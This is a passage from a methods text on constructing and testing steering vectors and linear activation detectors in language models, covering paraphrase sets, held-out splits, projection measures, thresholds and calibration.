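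Changing the vocabulary is the easiest way to paraphrase a prompt and probably the least demanding test. The best measurements come from robotics. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, reworded the instructions for OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written command. On one set of ten tasks, replacing words with synonyms lowered its success rate by 14.8 percentage points, while restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0 points. OpenVLA is an extreme case because its final training used one fixed sentence per task, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence about an ordinary chat model. But a paraphrase set that only swaps synonyms could easily miss the kind of change that matters most.

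A set should also contain some paraphrases that change only one thing. Li and colleagues have a category for typing errors and unusual capitalization, but one of its examples also rearranges the sentence. If the model fails on that example, nobody can tell whether the misspelling or the new word order caused the failure.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Li and colleagues document their procedure in enough detail to copy. For each of 40 robot tasks and five styles of rewording, they had one language model, Claude Opus 5, write ten candidate paraphrases, 2,000 in all. They instructed it to keep every object, colour, spatial relation and goal, and not to clear up ambiguities, since "the bowl" and "the black bowl on the left" can describe different tasks.

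A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether a robot following the candidate would have to do exactly what the original required. They also filtered the candidates using sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to lie close together when two sentences have similar meanings, and dropped any whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.55. For each task and style, they then picked the seven remaining candidates whose embeddings were farthest apart. The model calls for the whole collection cost $7.25.

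The two filters removed 118 candidates, of which the judge rejected 115 and the embedding filter 3. Embedding similarity mostly measures whether two sentences are about the same things, and one candidate the judge rejected had a cosine of 0.93 with the original even though it replaced careful placement with dropping. A cutoff high enough to exclude it would also have excluded most of the useful paraphrases, since the accepted structural rewrites had an average cosine of only 0.86.

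The judge did not catch every paraphrase that changed the task either. One of the researchers, who knew the study's hypotheses but could not see each paraphrase's style or task set, later reviewed the 240 paraphrases used to test the robot models and judged that 78 changed the task. This is one person's opinion, and some labels may be too strict, but a third is a lot for a set that had already passed two filters. Picking the candidates farthest apart may have raised that share, because a sentence with a changed meaning tends to lie farther out, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

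They then recalculated how much rewording lowered performance, using only the paraphrases that this person had accepted. Every result stayed inside its original 95% interval, so the errors did not overturn their findings. The errors did matter for some tasks, though. On a set where only the instruction identifies the goal, OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the paraphrases judged to change the task and 31.8 on the others, so some of the apparent fragility came from the model correctly following a changed instruction.

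A paraphrase can also change what a prompt asks for when testing a steering vector. "Praise the user" is easy to mistake for a paraphrase of "flatter the user", but praise can be sincere and deserved, and a candid reply to good work will contain some. Suppose the true gap between positives and negatives is 6 units, but a third of the positive test prompts no longer ask for the behaviour and have the same average as the negatives. The measured gap falls to 4, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the vector works poorly on new wording.

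In a steering study, it is sensible to have one model draft the paraphrases, a different model judge both sides of each pair, and at least one person who doesn't know the results read everything that will go into the test. With fifteen wordings, the reading takes a few minutes. The researcher should also run the unsteered model on each instruction and read some replies. If the model doesn't flatter anyone when told to "butter up" the user, that wording's activations are poor examples of flattery, even if a human reader would understand the instruction. All of this has to happen before anyone computes a projection, because a researcher who has seen the results may be tempted to discard the wordings on which the vector does badly.

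### Ten wordings or one

A simple model shows how much the extra wordings are worth. Let $d_{pi}$ be the positive activation minus the negative activation for question $i$ under paraphrase $p$, and write it as

$$d_{pi} = s + b_p + e_{pi}.$$

Here $s$ is the direction shared by all wordings, $b_p$ is the part specific to wording $p$, and $e_{pi}$ is the noise from the individual question. Both $b_p$ and $e_{pi}$ average to zero and are independent, with mean squared lengths $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. With $P$ paraphrases and $N$ different questions under each, the steering vector's expected squared distance from $s$ is

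$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PN}.$$

The wording part shrinks only with the number of wordings. The question noise shrinks with the total number of pairs.

Suppose, with invented values, that $\sigma_b^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 40$, so a single question is far noisier than a single wording. With 200 questions in one wording, the error is $4/1 + 40/200 = 4.2$. With ten wordings of 20 questions each, it is $4/10 + 40/200 = 0.6$, one-seventh as large for the same number of model runs. Increasing the first design to 2,000 questions would only reduce its error to 4.02.

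If $s$ has length 3 and the errors are again nearly at right angles to it, the cosine with $s$ is about $3/\sqrt{9 + 4.2} = 0.83$ for the vector from one wording and 0.97 for the vector from ten.

The formula assumes different questions under each wording. Reusing the same 20 questions under all ten wordings requires fewer questions, but it leaves whatever is peculiar to those questions in the vector. If 30 of the 40 units of noise belong to the question itself and recur under every wording, the error becomes $4/10 + 30/20 + 10/200 = 1.95$, about three times the 0.6 from fresh questions. For testing, however, it's useful to ask the same questions in every wording, so that the comparison between wordings isn't skewed by one of them getting easier questions.

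By this formula, adding wordings always helps. Forty wordings of five questions give 0.3. In practice, people can write and check only so many good paraphrases, and a fortieth that has drifted in meaning may do more harm than the gain calculated from the formula.

The formula also holds only if the wording parts average to zero, which they don't if every paraphrase has the same flaw. For example, every positive instruction might be longer than its negative, or one language model might have written all the positives with the same adjectives. Then $b_p = c + b'_p$, where all the paraphrases share $c$. If 1 of the 4 units of wording variance comes from $c$ and the other 3 vary, ten wordings give $1 + 3/10 + 40/200 = 1.5$, and no number of paraphrases brings the error below 1. Comparing vectors from different wordings will not reveal the flaw, since they all contain it. Someone has to read the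 positive and negative instructions side by side and look for unintended differences.

Li and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for a robot model that averages the actions it proposes under several instructions. The squared error is the squared length of the average bias plus a noise term that shrinks as the number of instructions grows. Their experiments illustrate both terms, although the robot executed the most central proposed action instead of the average. OpenVLA succeeded on 85.6% of trials with its training instruction and on 47.6% with a single paraphrase. Sampling four actions from one paraphrase and choosing the most central raised this to 58.0%, which suggests that doing so removed some noise. Choosing among three different paraphrases gave 53.2%, which they could not distinguish from a single paraphrase. Both results stayed far below 85.6% because all the paraphrases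 differed from the training instruction, and combining them could not remove the bias they shared.

### Seven prompt types and a misleading kind of stability

Braun comes closest to measuring $b_p$ directly for steering vectors, and the results also appear in a shorter paper with colleagues, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built the construction prompts in several ways for each of 36 behaviours, using Llama 2 7B Chat and the same split of 250 construction and 500 test questions as before.

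The construction prompts differ in three features, each present or absent:

- The answer letter or word already stands at the end of the prompt ("prefilled"), as in the myopia pairs described earlier.
- An instruction to show or avoid the behaviour precedes the question.
- Five worked examples, with answers that show or avoid the behaviour, precede the question.

That makes eight combinations. The bare question, with none of the three, would be identical on both sides, which leaves seven prompt types. These variations go well beyond paraphrase, but they change the surrounding text, length and answer format, as a good paraphrase set does.

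| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same prompt type, 200 to 500 sampled pairs | above 0.99 |
| Three prefilled types with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four prefilled types | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three types without a prefilled answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Redrawing the questions gives the same vector, but changing the prompt type while keeping the questions can give a nearly orthogonal one. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the direction is settled.

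The invented numbers from the previous section produce a milder version of this pattern. Two vectors built from separate sets of 200 questions in the same wording both contain $s$ and the same $b_p$, so their cosine is about $(9+4)/(9+4+0.2) = 0.98$. Two vectors built from different wordings share only $s$, so their cosine is $9/13.2 = 0.68$. Resampling the questions can't detect the wording component $b_p$, because only $e_{pi}$ changes between resamples.

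The prompt types in the table also differ in where the activation is recorded, so part of their disagreement has nothing to do with wording. With a prefilled answer, Braun records the activation at the answer token, when the model is about to produce the text after it. Without one, Braun records it at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to produce the answer itself. Braun suggests that these are different computations, which probably explains many of the lowest cosines. But the three types without a prefilled answer are all recorded at the end of the prompt, and the cosines between them are still only 0.32 to 0.44.

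The vectors that converge fastest are the most suspect here. Braun tested convergence by comparing vectors from small subsets of questions with a reference vector from 500. For most behaviours, the plain prefilled type needed about 150 pairs to pass a cosine similarity of 0.95. Types with an instruction and no prefilled answer passed it with ten. Braun's explanation, that instructions produce more consistent activation differences, is plausible. But in those prompts the same instruction precedes every question, and the question is identical on both sides of each pair, so it largely cancels. A vector that mostly captured the wording of that instruction would converge just as quickly.

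The convergence curves also slightly overstate convergence, because Braun drew each subset from the same 500 pairs used for the reference vector. The two vectors therefore share data, and a "subset" of all 500 pairs would score exactly 1. For a behaviour that just reaches a cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs, removing the overlap would lower it to about 0.91, assuming sampling errors are at right angles to the true vector. Splitting the questions in half and comparing two vectors with no question in common would avoid this problem.

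With only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors of the same type vary too much for differences between types to be detectable. A small pilot that finds no difference between two wordings is therefore only weak evidence that they are equivalent.

### Two readings of the equal performance

The seven types of vector steered about equally well, even though they pointed in such different directions. Each moved the average answer towards the behaviour, and none was consistently the best across the 36 datasets. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

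Braun takes this to mean that the wording of the construction prompts matters little. The behaviour may have a complicated, non-linear representation in the model, and each prompt type gives a different linear approximation to it. If so, whether steering works depends on the behaviour, and better prompts won't help if the model represents that behaviour poorly. The high correlations across datasets fit this explanation, and the test design gives it some support. Vectors built from instructions or worked examples carried over to the 500 test questions, which all used one plain format with no instruction, worked examples or filled-in answer.

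Alternatively, the test may have been too narrow to show real differences between the vectors. It used one model and one format, and it measured each vector only by the average shift it caused between two answer tokens. Two vectors could both shift that average but affect a written reply differently. Braun also points out that the test format is the one normally used with the plain prefilled prompts and may have favoured the vectors built from them. If so, the other types may be better than they looked.

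The second reading is hard to dismiss because at least some of these vectors produced similar averages by moving different questions. If every vector worked through the same shared component, the questions that moved most under one vector should generally move most under the others. But the correlations across individual questions were very mixed, and many were negative for the type with only worked examples.

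A fairly small experiment would help decide between the two. It would split each vector from the seven prompt types into the part they all share and a remainder, then steer with the two parts separately at equal length. If only the shared part works, the remainders mostly reflect harmless wording. If the remainders also work, the model has several routes to the same answer, and a vector from one prompt type captures only one of them.

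For now, the equal averages are a reason not to spend weeks looking for the perfect instruction, but they don't justify building a vector from a single one. Any of the seven types will probably do if the goal is only to shift multiple-choice answers. However, anyone who claims that a vector represents flattery has to explain why another reasonable prompt gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it.

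### Dividing by whole wordings and whole questions

Pooling all the prompts and setting aside a random fifth for testing is a mistake. With ten wordings of 20 questions each, that fifth would almost certainly contain every wording used to build the vector, so it could not test new ones. If the questions recur under several wordings, it would also contain questions used to build the vector.

The researcher should assign whole wordings and whole questions instead. An invented project with 15 wordings and 300 questions might divide them like this:

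| | 200 construction questions | 40 validation questions | 60 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 construction wordings | compute the vector | – | test new questions only |
| 2 validation wordings | – | choose layer, position and multiplier | – |
| 3 held-out wordings | test new wordings only | – | test both together |

The cell at the bottom right holds 180 pairs and is the main test. The other two test cells help diagnose failures. If the vector does well on new questions and badly on new wordings, the researcher knows to add more paraphrases, but should then write new test wordings. The top-left cell would hold 2,000 pairs if every question appeared in every wording. The project uses 200 of them, with 20 different questions per wording.

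In the model from earlier, a random split would hide how much the gap between positives and negatives shrinks in a new wording. With one construction wording, the expected gap along the vector is $(9 + 4)/3.63 = 3.58$ for new questions in the old wording, because the wording component is present in both the vector and the test prompts. In a new wording, the gap is $9/3.63 = 2.48$, which is 31% lower. With ten construction wordings, it falls only 4%, from 3.03 to 2.90. Testing only in the old wordings would therefore favor the single-wording vector, even though it does worse in new wordings, which is the test that matters.

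Near-copies also have to stay on the same side of the split. If a model wrote 50 questions by changing the names in one template, those 50 count as a single group, and two instructions that differ only by a comma count as one wording. Worked examples in construction prompts must not come from the held-out questions.

Ideally, the held-out wordings also come from a different writer. Li and colleagues held out a set of paraphrases in a more conversational style, with polite openings and fillers, and never trained on it. But models from the same company wrote and judged every paraphrase in the study, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that instructions written by people would be a stronger test. For a steering vector, a colleague can write ten instructions in half an hour, and these won't share the construction set's writing habits if the colleague sees only a description of the behaviour and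 not the existing paraphrases.

Held-out wordings may also be easier than the construction ones. Before any retraining, OpenVLA succeeded on 57.6% of trials with the conversational set, compared with 47.6% on the main set of paraphrases. Li and colleagues therefore compared the retrained model with a control model on the same held-out instructions, since comparing only the retrained model's raw scores on the two sets would have made its transfer to new phrasing look better than it was. The retrained model had seen many phrasings and scored 83.6%, while the control had trained for equally long on the original sentences alone and scored 56.4%. A steering study can likewise test the many-wording vector and a one-wording vector, scaled to equal length, on the same held-out prompts.

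Three held-out wordings are enough to detect a vector that depends entirely on one phrase, but they leave a wide margin of error, no matter how many questions you test with each one.

### A ladder of tests

"Held-out" can mean anything from a new question in a familiar template to a different kind of task, so researchers should report which they used. The tests below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

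| New in the test | Example for the flattery vector | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Unseen requests after the old instructions | The vector works beyond its own questions, in these wordings |
| Wordings | Instructions by another writer | The vector follows the instruction's meaning across this range of phrasing |
| System prompts | The same requests, with the model set up as a shop assistant | The vector still works when other instructions surround it |
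| Answer format | Written replies instead of a choice of letter | The effect is not confined to one way of answering |
| Domain | Business plans, after construction on essays | The vector captures something general about flattery, in the domains tested |

The minimum test uses questions that were not used to construct the vector. Passing it rules out a vector that works only on its construction questions, and many published results rely on this test alone. Passing also supports a claim such as "this vector separates flattering from candid instructions in this template", which may be enough for an application with a fixed template.

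A paraphrase set is most useful for testing whether a steering vector works on new wordings, but the results support claims only about the kinds of variation in the test. If the test only replaces "flatter" with three synonyms, it doesn't show that the vector will work with a long instruction in the system message, or with a user who asks for encouragement without mentioning flattery.

The test with new system prompts changes text unrelated to the behaviour, as happens when someone else deploys the model. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found weaker steering when instructions in the system or user message changed.

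Changing the answer format is a particularly useful test for vectors built from multiple-choice questions, because such a vector can push the model only towards an answer letter or towards "yes". A written reply has no single answer letter at which to record an activation, so the researcher must use validation prompts to choose the tokens in advance.

A new domain is the hardest to define because there is no natural list of domains to sample from. If a vector works on business plans and poems, that supports a claim about those two domains and a reasonable guess about similar material. Choosing the domains before building the vector at least prevents the researcher from picking the ones where it worked.

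Passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that the vector will pass an easier one. A vector might carry over to business plans when the instruction keeps its original wording, but fail on essays when the instruction is rephrased. Testing works best when it changes one thing at a time first, to find where the vector fails, and then several together, since prompts in deployment will rarely differ in only one way.

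Every test on the ladder needs negatives that vary in the same way as the positives, because a result can be stable under rewording even when it hardly depends on what the words mean. In the robotics experiments, a stronger version of OpenVLA lost only 1.6 points under rewording on tasks that involved picking up a named object. When Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different object, it still fetched the original one 96.4% of the time. The scene alone was enough to identify the task, so the model hardly needed the words and rewording them did little harm. Similarly, a projection that stays high across fifteen phrasings of "flatter the user" is uninformative if it stays equally high when those phrasings ask for candour.

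## Projecting held-out activations onto the vector

To test detection, a researcher runs the unsteered model on held-out prompts and measures how far each activation lies along the vector. The calculation is simple, and mistakes usually come from using the test prompts to set one of its values.

### What to freeze

Before running any held-out prompts, the researcher fixes the vector $v$, the layer and the token position, along with a centre and a scale computed from the construction prompts. The centre is the midpoint between the two construction means, $\mu = (\mu^{+} + \mu^{-})/2$, and the scale is half the distance between them, $\lVert v\rVert/2$.

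1. Run the unsteered model on each held-out prompt, with the same chat template as before, and record the activation at the frozen layer and position.
2. Project it with the stored vector, centre and scale.
3. Only then attach the labels and compute the scores.

Many standard preprocessing functions subtract the mean of whatever batch they receive, so calling one on the held-out activations replaces the frozen centre with a new one and raises no error.

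### Four ways to turn an activation into a number

| Measure | Formula | If the activation doubles in length | If the same vector $c$ is added to every activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | $a \cdot v$ | doubles | rises by $c \cdot v$ |
| Unit-vector projection | $a \cdot v / \lVert v\rVert$ | doubles | rises by $c \cdot v / \lVert v\rVert$ |
| Cosine similarity | $a \cdot v / (\lVert a\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$ | stays the same | changes by a different amount for each activation |
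| Centred coordinate κ | $2(a-\mu)\cdot v / \lVert v\rVert^2$ | becomes $2\kappa + 2\mu\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert^2$ | rises by $2c \cdot v / \lVert v\rVert^2$ |

The raw dot product grows with the length of the vector, so raw scores from two different vectors are not comparable. Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ solves that and gives a distance in the same units as the activations.

Cosine similarity also divides by the activation's own length. This is reasonable in one respect, because models such as Llama rescale each activation to a standard size before a block processes it, so length may matter little to later computation. But it also lets the part of the activation at right angles to the vector affect the score. Suppose an activation has 8 units along the vector and 15 at right angles to it. Its length is 17 and its cosine is 0.47. If a longer prompt raises the 15 to 20, the cosine falls to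 0.37, though the activation still lies 8 units along the vector. Cosine can also reverse the ranking of two activations by projection. An activation with 6 units along the vector and 8 at right angles has a cosine of 0.60, while one with 5 along and 5 at right angles has a cosine of 0.71.

Braun uses the centred coordinate κ, which puts the construction means at −1 and +1. For the positive mean, $a - \mu = v/2$, so $\kappa = 2(v/2)\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert^2 = 1$, and the negative mean gives −1 in the same way. Adding $\lambda v$ to an activation raises its κ by $2\lambda$.

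Braun allows κ to be read as the strength of the behaviour only if the vector approximates the behaviour's direction well, the direction is the same in every context, and stronger behaviour means a larger component along it. A κ of 0.5 means that an activation lies three-quarters of the way from the negative mean to the positive mean, but someone has to read the replies to judge whether they are three-quarters as flattering.

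### Why measure from a reference point

The first two formulas measure from the zero vector. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no particular reason to treat zero as "behaviour absent". Activations share a large offset, and a model usually shows some level of most behaviours. They measure from the negative mean, with a coordinate α that is 0 there and 1 at the positive mean, so $\kappa = 2\alpha - 1$. "Affine" means linear plus a constant.

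Marshall and colleagues' evidence comes from steering. Directional ablation, an older method, removes an activation's component along the vector, which sets its projection to zero. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, this produced strings of digits and word fragments. When they instead set the component to its value at the negative mean, the model wrote coherent text. They tested their method on refusal in ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding the vector did, but not completely. Llama 3 8B responded to harmful and harmless prompts almost alike only at α values of −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the two means. They also chose each layer by inspecting the steering results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

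The choice of reference point matters less for detection. Subtracting a reference point shifts every projection by the same amount, so it can't change which prompts score highest. Cosine similarity is the exception, because subtracting a centre first also changes each activation's length and direction. The reference point matters once somebody gives zero a meaning, for example by flagging every reply with a positive score. Marshall and colleagues make a good case against using the zero vector, but their argument doesn't guarantee that a centre computed on construction prompts will be right for other prompts.

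### A new system prompt moves the baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the construction means lie at 2 and 8 along the unit vector. The midpoint is 5 and half the gap is 3, so $\kappa = (p - 5)/3$ for an activation with projection $p$. An activation at 6.5 has a κ of 0.5. If no activation is more than 0.8 from its group's mean, a threshold at κ = 0 separates the two groups without error.

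A new system prompt now adds 4 to every projection. The negatives average 6 (κ = 0.33) and the positives average 12 (κ = 2.33). Even the lowest negative, at 5.2, is just above the midpoint, so a threshold at κ = 0 classifies every negative as positive. Every positive still scores above every negative.

A system prompt about a warm, supportive shop assistant might shift all activations because its words precede every request, in which case the negative examples' higher scores are a measurement error. It might also make the model flatter people a little even when nobody asked it to, in which case the higher scores are correct. The projections are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to read the replies to tell which explanation is right.

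### d′, AUROC and threshold accuracy

Separation, written d′, is the gap between the two mean projections relative to their scatter:

$$d' = \frac{m^{+} - m^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2}\right)}},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections in each group. Braun's version takes the absolute value of the gap. That does no harm on construction prompts, where the positives always average higher. On held-out prompts it could turn a vector that ranks the groups backwards into an apparent success, so it's better to keep the sign.

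Sadeghi and Becker measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Otherwise AUROC and d′ can disagree, because a few extreme activations can inflate the standard deviations and lower d′ while hardly changing the ranking.

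Threshold accuracy is the share of prompts whose projections fall on the correct side of a cutoff fixed in advance. If the two groups differ in size, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two groups' accuracies, is a better choice.

The next table uses the same means as before, but with a more realistic standard deviation of 3 in each group.

| Score | Question it answers | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
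|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | How far apart are the groups, relative to their scatter? | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AUROC | Does a positive usually score above a negative? | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Balanced accuracy at κ = 0 | Does the frozen rule decide correctly? | 84% | 68% |

AUROC is unaffected only when every comparison stays within one system prompt. If the positives and negatives are each split evenly between the old and new prompts, AUROC falls to 0.88. If all the positives come from the old prompt (mean 8) and all the negatives from the new one (mean 6), it falls to 0.68. AUROC is therefore worth reporting for each system prompt as well as for the pooled set.

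A rule with a good AUROC can also be useless as an alarm when flattering replies are rare. At the old threshold, the rule flags 84% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 16% of the others. If only 1% of 10,000 replies are flattering, it correctly flags 84 and raises about 1,570 false alarms, so only one flag in twenty is correct.

In real detectors too, the ranking can transfer better than the threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits a direction and a threshold separately in each of 20 domains, using a model with about a billion parameters, and tests each pair on all the other domains. Average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of negatives in its own domain flagged a median of 7% in other domains, and 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. The threshold therefore usually transferred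 well, but it did poorly in a minority of domains, which an average would hide.

In other cases the ranking itself is poor, and no threshold can fix it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that activation-based risk detectors had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast, but 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched prompts. Choosing a new threshold on matched training pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329. A moved baseline can't explain that result, because a new threshold would have corrected for it.

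### Re-centring and calibration sets

A researcher might respond to the shifted projections by recomputing the centre from the test data. The new group means are 6 and 12, so the new midpoint is 9, and accuracy returns to 100% in the version with little scatter. This hides the failure, but anyone who uses the vector will still encounter it, because computing that midpoint requires knowing which test prompts are positive. Recomputing the scale as well also hides any change in the gap between the groups, since they then average −1 and +1 by definition, even if the gap has shrunk from 6 units to 0.6.

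Choosing a threshold with the test labels is another form of the same mistake. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of models that detect pneumonia in medical images of children, doing this raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.083 compared with choosing thresholds on validation data. The study calls the procedure an "invalid oracle" and reports the figure only to measure this gap.

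A separate calibration set is legitimate if the researcher could collect the same kind of set in real use and none of its prompts appear in the test. A neutral set, made of ordinary prompts unrelated to the behaviour, is the easiest to justify. In the example, the researcher runs 100 neutral requests under both system prompts, finds that their projections rise by an average of 4, and moves the threshold from 5 to 9 before looking at any test prompt. This works if the system prompt shifts neutral requests and flattering ones equally. If it raised the flattering ones by only 1, to an average of 9, the corrected threshold would miss about half of them.

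Some studies don't need a threshold. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compares replies written under various personas with replies from a plain "person" baseline, for the same 200 people seeking support, and reports only the paired difference in projection. Subtracting removes whatever the two conditions share. The result supports a claim that replies under one persona project higher than replies under another, but not that any particular reply is empathetic.

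Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use a fixed set of 300 prompts from general benchmarks to transfer directions between model families. They run these prompts through the new model and subtract their mean activation before computing cosines. The new model needs no labelled examples of the behaviour. On separate test prompts, the average AUROC across ten behaviours was 0.95 for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, while Gemma did worse. AUROC measures ranking, so these scores don't show that a fixed threshold would transfer. Some of the contrasts were also easy. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news items, and AUROCs for this contrast were 0.99 or higher in those four families. The contrast between anger and joy, drawn from a single dataset, averaged 0.77.

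An unlabelled sample of the new traffic is riskier as a centre, because its average depends on its proportion of positives. If half are positive, the mean is 9, which is the right midpoint. If a tenth are positive, the mean is $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.6$, and with a standard deviation of 3, a threshold there would flag 42% of the negatives. The researcher needs a decent estimate of the proportion before using the sample.

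Another approach sets the threshold at the value that flags a chosen share of known negatives, say 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), uses the term "calibration transfer" for how well a threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate on other harmless traffic. Curated instruction sets can differ a lot from what real users type, so a threshold set on curated prompts needs checking on real ones.

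Using labelled calibration prompts from the new setting is also fair if they stay out of the test, but it changes what the result shows. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applies a detector built on ordinary dialogue to records of AI agents at work. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.87, but the best threshold had moved, so the researchers adjusted it on small labelled samples of the new records. This shows that the detector can work with a few labels from each new setting. If no such labels will be available, the relevant result is the one at the original threshold.

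### When the test prompt has no answer yet

Braun's construction prompts end with the answer letter, while the test prompts stop one token earlier, at the opening parenthesis. This works for a steering test but creates a mismatch for projection, because at the parenthesis the model is still predicting the answer letter. Code that takes the last token in both cases will run without an error but compare activations from different positions.

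The mismatch could move the baseline, as the system prompt did, because parentheses and letters have different average activations. It could also ruin the ranking, since the difference between two written answers need not point the same way as the difference between two intended ones. There are three sound ways to proceed:

- Fill in both answers on the held-out questions and read the activation at the letter. This tests whether the vector recognises a myopic answer in the text of new questions. It doesn't test whether the vector predicts what the model would choose. Braun's separation scores also use filled-in letters, but on the construction prompts, which inflates them.
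- Let the model answer, read the activation at the letter it wrote, and label the prompt by that choice. If the model almost always prefers the later reward, there will be few positives, and the estimate will be rough.
- Build a different vector from activations at the end of the prompt, using instructions and no filled-in answer, then read the test prompts at the same point. Marshall and colleagues work this way for refusal. They record at the last token of the whole chat template, just before the first word of the reply.

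A researcher needs the last of these to claim that a vector gives advance warning of a behaviour. The second can only detect a choice the model has already made.

### One token or an average

A written reply has no answer letter, so the researcher must choose between using the activation at one token and averaging over many. For the dot product, the unit-vector projection and κ, averaging the activations and then projecting gives the same result as projecting each token's activation and then averaging. The order matters for cosine similarity because activation norms vary between tokens.

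Averaging removes a lot of noise but dilutes behaviour that occupies only part of a reply. If a tenth of the tokens are flattery and average 8, while the rest average 2, the whole reply averages 2.6 and falls well below a threshold of 5. Comparing every token with the threshold would find the flattering sentence but would also raise more false alarms. If reply averages have a standard deviation of 1 around their group's mean and single tokens have a standard deviation of 3, the same threshold misclassifies about 0.1% of averages and 16% of tokens.

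Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, take the threshold from averages and apply it to tokens. They give the model 50 scenarios in which it has made a mistake and a user asks about it. The system prompts for honest and dishonest replies differ only in a closing instruction. They average each reply's activations and train a logistic regression classifier, which learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ and predicts "honest" whenever $w \cdot a + b > 0$. They use $w/\lVert w\rVert$ as the steering direction, so the boundary lies at a projection of

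$$m = -\frac{b}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The fit therefore determines the boundary, so there is no extra setting to tune. During generation, both methods steer the model only at tokens that project below $m$. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every such token to a fixed target, $\mu^{+} + \alpha\sigma^{+}$, where $\mu^{+}$ and $\sigma^{+}$ are here the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies' projections. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds $2\alpha(m - p)$ to a token's projection $p$, which reflects it across the boundary when $\alpha = 1$.

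With invented values of $m = 5$, $\mu^{+} = 8$ and $\sigma^{+} = 1$, both methods leave a token at 6 unchanged. The target method with $\alpha = 2$ moves a token at 4.9 to 10, while the mirror method with $\alpha = 1$ moves it only to 5.1. A small error in the threshold can therefore change the result far more under the target method.

Herbster and colleagues found that individual tokens from honest and dishonest replies remain separated. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions projected near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved them too and made the model less capable. The mirror method preserved capability better. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of a mistake, so its training did not determine where a question about geography would fall. Including neutral text when setting the threshold would at least have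 revealed the problem before deployment.

The best setting for honesty on Llama was $\alpha = 36$, the largest value tried, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. Activations at single tokens probably vary much more than reply averages, so this distance is less extreme than it sounds. Even so, such a target is hard to describe as a typical honest activation.

### Other linear directions

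The mean difference is rarely the best linear detector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects it for scatter,

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which records how much activations vary in each direction. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) arrives at the same direction by maximising a measure that, for independent groups, is d′ divided by $\sqrt{2}$. With the true covariance, then, LDA gives the largest d′ of any direction.

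In the earlier two-axis example, the gap is 2 on each axis and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The mean difference weights both axes equally and has a d′ of 1.26. LDA weights the axis with the smaller standard deviation nine times as heavily as the other and has a d′ of 2.11. If the scatter is normal, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.93. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78.

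In practice the true covariance has to be estimated. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so LDA needs regularisation, a correction that stabilises the estimate. A flexible enough method can also find a direction on which each group collapses to a single value. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) lists this as "maximal data piling". Such a direction has an infinite d′ on the prompts used to find it, but that doesn't show how well it separates new ones. Braun projected the same 1,000 activations that trained the LDA classifier and found no overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, whereas projections onto the mean difference often overlapped heavily. The contrast may reflect better use of the data or just a closer fit to it, and telling which would require held-out activations.

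Logistic regression chooses the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. If a direction separates the groups perfectly, that probability keeps rising as the weights grow, so this method also needs regularisation. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, the resulting direction was usually close to the mean difference. The average cosine between the two was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty on Llama. It fell to 0.80 for honesty on Qwen, where the groups overlapped more.

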